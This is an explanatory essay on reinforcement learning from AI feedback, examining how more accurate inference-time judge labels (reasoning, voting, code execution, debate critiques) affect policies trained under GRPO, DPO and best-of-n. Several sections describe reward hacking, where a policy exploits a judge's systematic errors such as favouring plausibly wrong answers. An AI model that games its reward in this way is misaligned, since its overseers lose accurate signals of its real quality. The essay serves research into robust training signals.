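# Better inference-time labels and the policies trained on them

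## Labels, judges and the policies trained on them

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on grades from another model. It developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which humans do the grading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the first model against the reward model's scores.

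The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The *judge* is the model that grades those answers. It can be a reward model, which outputs a number, or an ordinary language model prompted to give a grade. The *label* is the grade the judge gives an answer. A developer who wants better labels can train a better judge, or leave the judge's weights alone and let it compute for longer on each answer by having it reason before grading, vote several times, run code or read a critique. *Inference-time labels* are labels whose quality depends on that extra computation.

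In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) got more accurate labels from some judges by showing them a critic's argument. They trained no policy, so they did not test how better labels affect a policy trained on them. They caution in their limitations section that "Better labels do not guarantee that policies trained on them improve or stay robust."

### The training loop

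In each round of training, the policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and the judge labels every answer. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with favorable labels more probable and those with unfavorable labels less probable. The next round starts from the slightly changed policy.

Nothing in this loop checks whether an answer is right. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, acknowledges that existing methods all fully trust the reward signal. Yet it reports that roughly 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset carefully labeled by well-trained annotators.

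Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes an *advantage* for each one, which is the answer's label minus the group's average label, divided by the standard deviation of the group's labels. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero has no effect. To prevent large, sudden changes to the policy, GRPO caps how much a single update can gain from shifting any token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

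For example, a judge might score four answers, of which only A is right, giving 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The table compares accurate labels with those of a judge that wrongly accepts B.

| Answer | Truth | Accurate label | Advantage | Judge's label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
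| D | wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

With accurate labels, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43; with the judge's labels, both are 0.5. This one mistake pushes the policy toward B instead of away from it, as strongly as toward A, and also weakens the push toward A. If the judge instead rejects all four answers, every label equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. If it rejects A and accepts B, then B gets +1.73 and A gets −0.58. The calculation does not depend on the source of the labels, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for labels of 0 and 1 from an answer checker.

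Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on examples that each contain a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The loss falls as the policy widens the gap in log-probability between the two answers, relative to the gap in the starting model. DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no new answers during training. The pairs come from the initial model, so late in training the policy may be learning from answers it would no longer write. The label is only a comparison, and as Lambert points out, the preferred answer may itself be wrong, since labelers choose among the answers they are given.

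In best-of-n, the policy draws n answers and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest, with no training involved. Researchers like it as a low-compute stand-in for training, partly because the amount of selection has an exact formula. They usually measure selection by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

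### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong according to an answer key the judge does not see (the *ground truth*).

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 10 of 20, or 50%, so the judge does no better than a coin toss on wrong answers. Its overall accuracy is 82%, but a judge that accepted every answer would get 80%.

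*Macro-F1* exposes this by scoring the two classes separately. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers given this verdict that deserved it) and recall (the share of answers deserving this verdict that got it). Here F1 is 0.89 for right answers and 0.53 for wrong ones, and macro-F1 is their unweighted average, 0.71. The accept-everything judge gets the same 0.89 on right answers but zero on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because some ways of presenting an answer make judges more likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong, and accuracy can hide that.

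The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between verdict and truth. With TP and FP for right and wrong answers accepted, and TN and FN for wrong and right answers rejected, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The MCC for the table is 640 / 1,537, or 0.42. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, chose MCC because it uses all four cells of the table and is less distorted than accuracy when one class dominates. They track it during training, and a falling MCC is their working definition of *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task. In the runs that train against a judge, they use ground truth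 only for evaluation, since anyone with an answer key for the real task would train on it instead.

Some judges output scores rather than verdicts. Kenton and colleagues, for example, sample their judge eight times per answer and use the share of favorable votes as the reward. Scores are commonly measured by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has only two possible scores, accept and reject, and its AUC is 0.70. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. Its drawback here is that it usually pools answers to different prompts, while GRPO and best-of-n compare answers to the same prompt. A judge could therefore get a high AUC largely by recognizing which prompts are easy.

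All of these numbers depend on both the judge and the set of answers it grades. Suppose the judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, but the problems are harder, so that only 20 of the 100 answers are right. It now accepts 18 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Accuracy drops to 58% and MCC to 0.32. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 12% to 69%, so a policy training on these labels would get most of its reward for wrong answers.

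The two kinds of error may also differ in how much damage they do. Elasky and colleagues consider false positives more serious because they teach the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward from good work. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it understates the harm of false negatives under GRPO. If the judge rejects a right answer and accepts another answer in the group, the right answer gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

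### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The modest claim about a better judge is that it labels a fixed set of answers more accurately. Testing this takes a set of answers and an answer key. Elasky and colleagues report a result of this kind. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, lists "Test-time labels only" among the reasons not to read too much into the experiments.

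A stronger claim is that a policy trained on the better labels scores higher on ground truth than one trained on the worse labels. Testing this takes at least two training runs that differ only in their labels, and a final measurement made without the judge. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set is not enough to establish the claim, because the set came from one policy at one point in time. Suppose a judge has a 5% false-positive rate, and all its false positives are wrong answers in one peculiar style that it always accepts. The style may become more common during training even if it is rare at first, because it is rewarded every time it appears.

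The most demanding claim is that the policy is *robust*, meaning that its true quality holds under longer training, under judges it was not trained on, and on new tasks. A run that someone stopped at a good moment is weak evidence for that. Robustness matters in practice because, as Kenton and colleagues explain, nobody can identify the best checkpoint without an answer key. The developer has to rely on training to reach a good policy and stay there.

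### The rise and fall of the true score

The standard demonstration that one of these claims can be true while another is false predates most LLM judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how real quality changes as a policy optimizes an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a *gold-standard judge* and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold-standard judge's score.

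The proxy's score went on rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked, and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the true score improves at first and β is how fast the improvement goes sour. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain vanishes at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n formula passed a fair test: Gao and colleagues settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the origin, where its slope is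 infinite.

To explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off, Gao and colleagues start from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They attribute most of the decline to the proxy failing on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Random noise alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would partly select for lucky noise, and the expected true gain would be the proxy gain times Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise)). This fraction is one half when the noise varies as much as the truth, and it is never negative, so the true score would not be expected to fall. The distinction matters for inference-time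 labels because averaging several votes reduces random noise but does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

In the same experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β and reached better gold scores. More training data also helped once a proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons. Better judges therefore allowed more real improvement before the decline set in. But these judges were better because of their size or training, and Gao and colleagues did not vary how long a judge computes on an answer. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point, a common remedy, worked no better in their setup than stopping early, though they suspect that this result depends on the training settings. They also tested only one environment and thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

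*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related algorithms, using GPT-4-judged win rates in place of the gold score. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fits about as well.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) rebuilt the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and asked how high the peak can get when the proxy is trained on M comparisons. In their simplified model, the true gain cannot exceed σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further does not raise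 this limit, and only more comparisons can. Their effect is small: if the peak grew with √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by a factor of about 1.4. The measured peaks fit that form closely, though log M fits almost as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise flipped about a third of the comparison labels. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting a fixed pool of sampled answers, and left policy training to future work.

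## How extra computation makes a label more accurate

Reasoning, voting, running code and reading a critique each remove different errors from a judge's labels.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A conventional reward model reads a problem and an answer and outputs a score directly. A reasoning judge first writes a chain of thought, in which it can redo a calculation, try an edge case or recheck its own grading. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests ordinary reasoning models as judges, using prompts and no extra training. After reasoning, the model outputs 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The score is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0, so even a single judgment reflects the model's degree of confidence.

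The judge can also grade an answer one step at a time. For each step k, it receives the problem and the answer up to step k, then writes a new chain of thought about that step alone. This makes it check every step, whereas a judge grading the whole answer at once might skim.

The paper compares these methods on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems in which human annotators marked the first paragraph containing an error, if any. The table gives F1 scores for finding that paragraph. The methods in the two middle columns use about the same amount of computation because the solutions average 7.56 steps.

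| Judge | One verdict | Majority of 8 verdicts | Each step separately | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The weights are the same in every row, so the gains come from the extra computation alone. The best conventional judge in the comparison, a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained to grade individual steps, scored 78.3.

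Checking each step gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, independently each time, it rejects about 22% of right answers that have eight steps. In the paper, step-by-step judges have higher precision but lower recall than judges that grade the whole answer. On grade-school problems, the easiest of the four problem sets, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge's score fell from 83.9 to 80.3 when it checked each step.

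The paper also uses its judges for best-of-n, on seven benchmarks with answers from three models. Without selection, the models scored 38.2% on average. The best reasoning judge, which averaged a whole-answer score and a step-by-step score, raised this to 52.0% by choosing among 8 answers. The best conventional judge reached 48.2% with 8 answers and 50.6% with 64. One of the weaker conventional judges reached 40.2% with 2 answers but fell to 35.5% with 64, which is worse than not selecting. This is the decline that Gao and colleagues described, measured against an answer key. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* suggests that reasoning judges are less prone to it. The evidence is thin, because the reasoning judges were tested only up to n = 8, where eight of the ten conventional judges were still improving too.

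Best-of-n is also an easier test of the judge than training, because the judge only grades answers the policy already writes, and a mistake results in one bad pick instead of training the policy to repeat it.

### Repeated verdicts

A judge that samples its reasoning at random may accept an answer on one attempt and reject it on the next. A majority vote over several attempts removes some of this noise. In the table above, voting helped QwQ-32B-Preview most, by 20.6 points, and brought it from far behind the other 32-billion-parameter judges to within about 6 points of them. This is consistent with many of its mistakes being random errors that it rarely repeated.

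A mistake that the judge makes most of the time becomes even more likely under voting. Suppose the judge accepts a certain answer with probability p, independently on each attempt. A majority of nine verdicts accepts it with probability

Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9.

| Chance that one verdict accepts the answer | Chance that a majority of nine accepts it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
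| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% |

Suppose p is the probability that a single verdict accepts a wrong answer. If p is 20%, a majority vote of nine independent verdicts accepts the answer about 2% of the time. If p is 70%, the vote accepts it about 90% of the time. When wrong answers are split evenly between these two kinds, the false-positive rate is 45% with one verdict and 46% with nine. Voting takes nine times the computation here without reducing the false-positive rate, and the judge's mistakes become more predictable because nearly all of them are on the second kind of answer.

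Kenton and colleagues score an answer by its share of favorable votes, which avoids the jump from 70% to 90%. The wrong answer's expected score stays at 0.7 however many votes the judge casts. But a right answer that the judge accepts 60% of the time still ranks below it, and more votes only make this wrong ranking more certain. Correcting the ranking requires giving the judge a different way of checking or information it did not have.

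### Running code

A judge can also check answers by running code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge called TIR-Judge that does this. It receives a prompt and one or more answers, but no reference answer. It writes some reasoning and a short program, an interpreter runs the program, and the judge reads the output before it continues. At the end, it gives a score or picks the best answer.

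In one TIR-Judge example, the prompt asks for a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B and found that B was not all in capitals, so it preferred A. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge started from, tried to count by reading. It found 23 in A and 20 in B, concluded that both failed, and preferred B for having more. Voting would probably not have helped, since a judge that misses more than half of the Os is likely to fall short of 40 again on the next try.

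The tool helps only with errors that a program can expose. Xu and colleagues also trained a text-only version on the same data. The version that could run code was more accurate on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

Access to an interpreter was also not enough by itself for Qwen3-8B. On a benchmark where the judge picks the correct answer from two, it scored 65.5% without the tool and 65.7% with it. When it scored answers one at a time, the tool lowered its result from 61.1% to 56.7%. The 8-billion-parameter judge reached 75.7% on pairs only after reinforcement learning on about 26,000 preference examples. Much of the quality of TIR-Judge's labels therefore comes from training the judge, so they are only partly inference-time labels. A stronger model may not need that training, since Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 74.8% to 78.0% when Xu and colleagues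 gave it only the tool.

In best-of-n tests, TIR-Judge beat RRM, a judge that reasons only in text, by 3.9 to 6.7 points on competition math and on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The paper leaves training a policy with the judge to future work.

### An independent critique

A judge that reasons, votes or runs code must still find any flaw in an answer by itself. Elasky and colleagues tested whether another model could point out the flaw. A strong model, the *proposer*, answers a problem, and a second copy, the *critic*, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is right. The critic is free to agree with the proposer, so both can be right. Some earlier debate experiments instead assigned each side a position, so a model might have to defend an answer it would not have endorsed.

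The experiments compare four formats, which differ in what the judge reads. The table shows them for one pair of models, with Qwen3.5-122B as both proposer and critic and Qwen3.5-35B as judge. The token counts exclude the tokens used to write the original answer.

| Format | What the judge reads, besides the problem | Macro-F1 | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | the answer | 0.66 | 21,100 |
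| Consultancy | the answer and the proposer's defense of it | 0.69 | 38,000 |
| Critique | the answer and the critic's opening statement | 0.85 | 30,600 |
| Debate | the answer, the critic's opening statement, and further speeches by both | 0.83 | 60,300 |

The critique format gave much better labels than consultancy while using fewer tokens, so what the extra computation is used for matters more here than the amount. Elasky and colleagues also tested adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. This raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the same judge, which is within the noise, and lowered it by 5.6 points for a smaller judge.

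In all, they tested five pairings of debater and judge. Three worked on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer is a colored grid that must exactly match a hidden one. In the next table, the gain is debate's macro-F1 minus consultancy's, in points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking.

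| Debater / judge | Problems | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain | Own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
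| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two results are not, but those experiments could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers than under consultancy. For Qwen3.5-35B, wrongly accepted answers fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts. Since about 26% of the answers were wrong, its false-positive rate fell from roughly 61% to 33%. By the same calculation, the rate fell from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5. The share of verdicts that rejected a right answer changed by less than 3 percentage points.

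Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat for this purpose, because hearing only the proposer's side made both judges accept more wrong answers on the puzzles. Opus 4.5 accepted 8.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers with a critique than when it read the answer alone. Its labels still improved overall, because it also accepted 33.3 points more of the right answers. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false positives would therefore have benefited from the critique with only two of these three judges.

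### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings by two conditions, both of which have to hold.

The critic has to classify answers better than the judge does on its own. In the first pairing, the critic's own verdicts work out to a macro-F1 of about 0.86, against 0.66 for the judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the last pairing was only 0.7 points better. Models are usually better at checking answers than at producing them, but this does not ensure that the critic is better than the judge. It was true in all five pairings, where the debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems and classified 76% to 91% of the answers correctly.

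The judge also has to check what the critic claims. To measure whether it does, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had derived or traced anything itself. No human has checked these ratings, but the differences are large. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% of its correct verdicts when it read only the answer, but in just 16% when it also read the critic's opening statement.

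The programming problem "Construct a tree" illustrates both conditions. Given a number of nodes n and a target s, the program has to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if that is impossible. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The root's subtree has size n, and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of size at least 1, so the smallest possible total is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. A star, in which every other node is attached directly to the root, achieves this minimum.

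The proposer's program rejected targets below n, but it should have rejected all targets below 2n − 1. With n = 3 and s = 3, it printed "Yes" and built a star whose total was 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. When the judge saw only the program, it traced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no error, and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the lower bound was wrong and gave the star as the reason. The judge derived the bound again, traced the case n = 3, s = 3, and rejected the program, which passes only 4 of 10 hidden tests. The judge could follow and test an objection it hadn't come up with.

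In a gpt-oss transcript, a correct objection had no effect. The critic noted that the program fails for n = 0, where it prints 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote in a table that the program handles n = 0 as a special case, which it does not, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The paper stresses that the two conditions are still a hypothesis, because they are based on only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiments can't show whether one alone would be enough. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models.

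The judge may not be needed. In the successful pairings, judges that read the critique came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer who used the critic's verdict as the label would have done about as well. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that the developer may not trust the stronger model, but nobody had trained these critics to mislead.

### What changes the size of the gain

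The critic's opening statement accounts for essentially all of the improvement. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not change measurably. Leaving those speeches out roughly halves the number of tokens in the first pairing. Elasky and colleagues leave open the possibility that rebuttals are useful in training, where debaters could learn to use them better.

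The 14.0 points in the first pairing depend heavily on the judge and its instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and look for a concrete input that makes the program fail. They repeated the grading with a simpler prompt, and also with the 122-billion-parameter model as judge.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
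|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scores barely changed, while consultancy scores rose closer to them. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that made the 35B judge worse when it had no critic, and the authors consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate of the gain. However, the same simplification lowered gpt-oss-20B's score by 6.9 points when it read the answer alone, possibly in part because it began to format its verdicts incorrectly.

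More reasoning can create errors as well as remove them. The skeptical prompt appears to have backfired because a judge told to find a failing case may invent one. In one transcript, Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program because it supposedly writes to position −1 of a list, which in Python overwrites the last element. The line just above rules that case out. The program passes all ten tests, and the critic had rightly endorsed it. An interpreter would probably have caught the judge's mistake, but these judges traced programs without running them. Critics also invent bugs. They objected to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases on code, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% on the puzzles.

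The answer key can also be wrong. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, debate raised the judge's false-positive rate from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues blame the benchmark, and their automated review found problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and last day. A series from January 1 to January 10 should have ten dates, but the test expects nine. A judge that accepts a program returning ten dates has read the task correctly, but its answer is counted as a false positive.

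In pilot debates on math problems graded only on the final answer, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. A critic that correctly objected to the reasoning could therefore be marked wrong because the final answer matched the key. Elasky and colleagues plan to try math graded with a rubric next. They have not yet tested whether critiques help with research proposals or long pieces of writing, the kinds of work they ultimately want better labels for.

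## What label accuracy implies about the trained policy

A judge's accuracy better predicts what a policy will learn when the judge's error rates stay constant as the policy's answers change.

### Errors unrelated to the answer's content

Let a be the policy's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. The judge gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts. It accepts right answers at its true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at its false-positive rate (FPR), so the policy's expected reward is

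R = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a.

With the earlier example's true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and false positive rate (FPR) of 50%, a policy that is right 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.82, and one that is right 20% of the time gets 0.58. If the two rates stay fixed, reward rises linearly with accuracy, with a slope of TPR − FPR, known as *Youden's index* or J. As long as J is positive, the policy can increase its reward only by being right more often. J is 0.4 for this judge, so ten more percentage points of accuracy raise the average reward by 0.04.

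Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the labels. For a policy that is right half the time, this gap is 2 with perfect labels and 0.87 with the judge above. In their model, the probability p of a wrong answer to a prompt changes at the rate

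dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Among judges with positive J, noise changes only how fast the policy improves, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate".

They estimate that a judge with J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their equations suggest a worse slowdown late in training. With perfect labels, the error rate p then shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth takes ten times as long. If the judge ever rejects right answers, p shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and the same cut takes a hundred times as long. By then nearly all answers are right, and most of the variation in the labels comes from mistaken rejections.

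To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the resulting labels at fixed rates. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
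|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at the point the model predicts. But the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim that every run ends in the same place.

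The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ. False positives do more harm than false negatives, and GRPO's normalization may explain part of this, because it gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when rewards are rarer in its group. If the policy were right 13% of the time on every prompt, then in groups of eight, the average advantage of right answers would be about 0.75 higher than that of wrong ones if the judge made only false negatives, and about 0.60 higher if it made only false positives.

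### Does random noise change where training ends?

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) disputes "rate, not fate" and concludes that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace much of the disagreement to the training setup. Rad and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Their model predicts that, with such a penalty, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back toward the reference. Noise weakens the push, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training does not help. The experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used a penalty and a fixed number of epochs, and random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Since developers often train with such a penalty and always stop at some point, they should expect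 random noise to lower final accuracy.

Label errors sometimes reduce the trained policy's performance only slightly. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with some probability, flipped all the labels in a group together. The average test score was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% of groups flipped and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. They caution that the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

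Flipping every label in a group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the correct one. A group of all right answers still produces no update, because the flipped labels are also equal. If the noise instead flips one label in a group of four right answers, that answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, when all four should get zero. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues found a final score of 0.883 when they flipped whole groups and 0.863 when they flipped labels individually, compared with 0.884 without noise. Most of their comparisons of this kind use one or two runs.

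Tolerance for label noise also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on a math benchmark when trained without noise and 72.0% when the labels for 40% of questions were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the simple model predicts only slower learning. The prediction for J = 0 also has exceptions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from entirely random rewards, a result researchers still dispute. One proposed reason is that the model had seen the benchmark before. A policy's improvement on an old test is therefore weak evidence that its labels were informative.

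If the error rates are known and fixed, the reward identity also gives a correction: (label − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) build two corrections on this noise model. They have to apply them after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel the effect of subtracting one constant from every label and dividing by another. One correction needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by sending some rejected answers to a second judge. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. The corrections assume that the judge errs equally often on all right answers and equally often on all wrong ones, which is not true of real judges.

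### A judge that prefers plausible errors

Suppose the starting policy gives three kinds of answers, and two judges accept them at these rates:

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | First judge accepts | Improved judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Plainly wrong | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| Plausibly wrong | 1% | 95% | 99% |

The first judge labels 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.39 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 89% of the answers correctly. Its false-positive rate is 12% and its J is 0.78, so it should be a good training signal if its error rates stay fixed. But a policy that always gives a plausibly wrong answer earns a reward of 0.95, the highest possible, while one that is always right earns 0.90.

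The improved judge is 97% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 4% and a J of 0.94. The policy that scores highest under this judge is still never right, and it scores 0.99 instead of 0.98. On that policy's outputs, the judge's accuracy falls from 97% to 1%.

The better labels do change how much optimization it takes for the policy to go wrong. Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The exact optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger 1/β means stronger optimization. The table shows the share of right answers at that optimum.

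| 1/β | First judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 97% | 98% |
| 50 | 83% | 97% |
| 100 | 29% | 96% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 89% |
| 500 | about 0% | 29% |

This reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. As optimization increases from 8 to 100, the first judge's reward rises from 0.90 to 0.94 while true accuracy falls from 97% to 29%. The improved judge barely raises the peak, but the decline takes five times as much optimization because its preference for plausible errors is 1 point instead of 5. Both judges would produce good policies if training stopped early. Longer training would reveal a large difference between the judges, and long enough training would make both policies fail.

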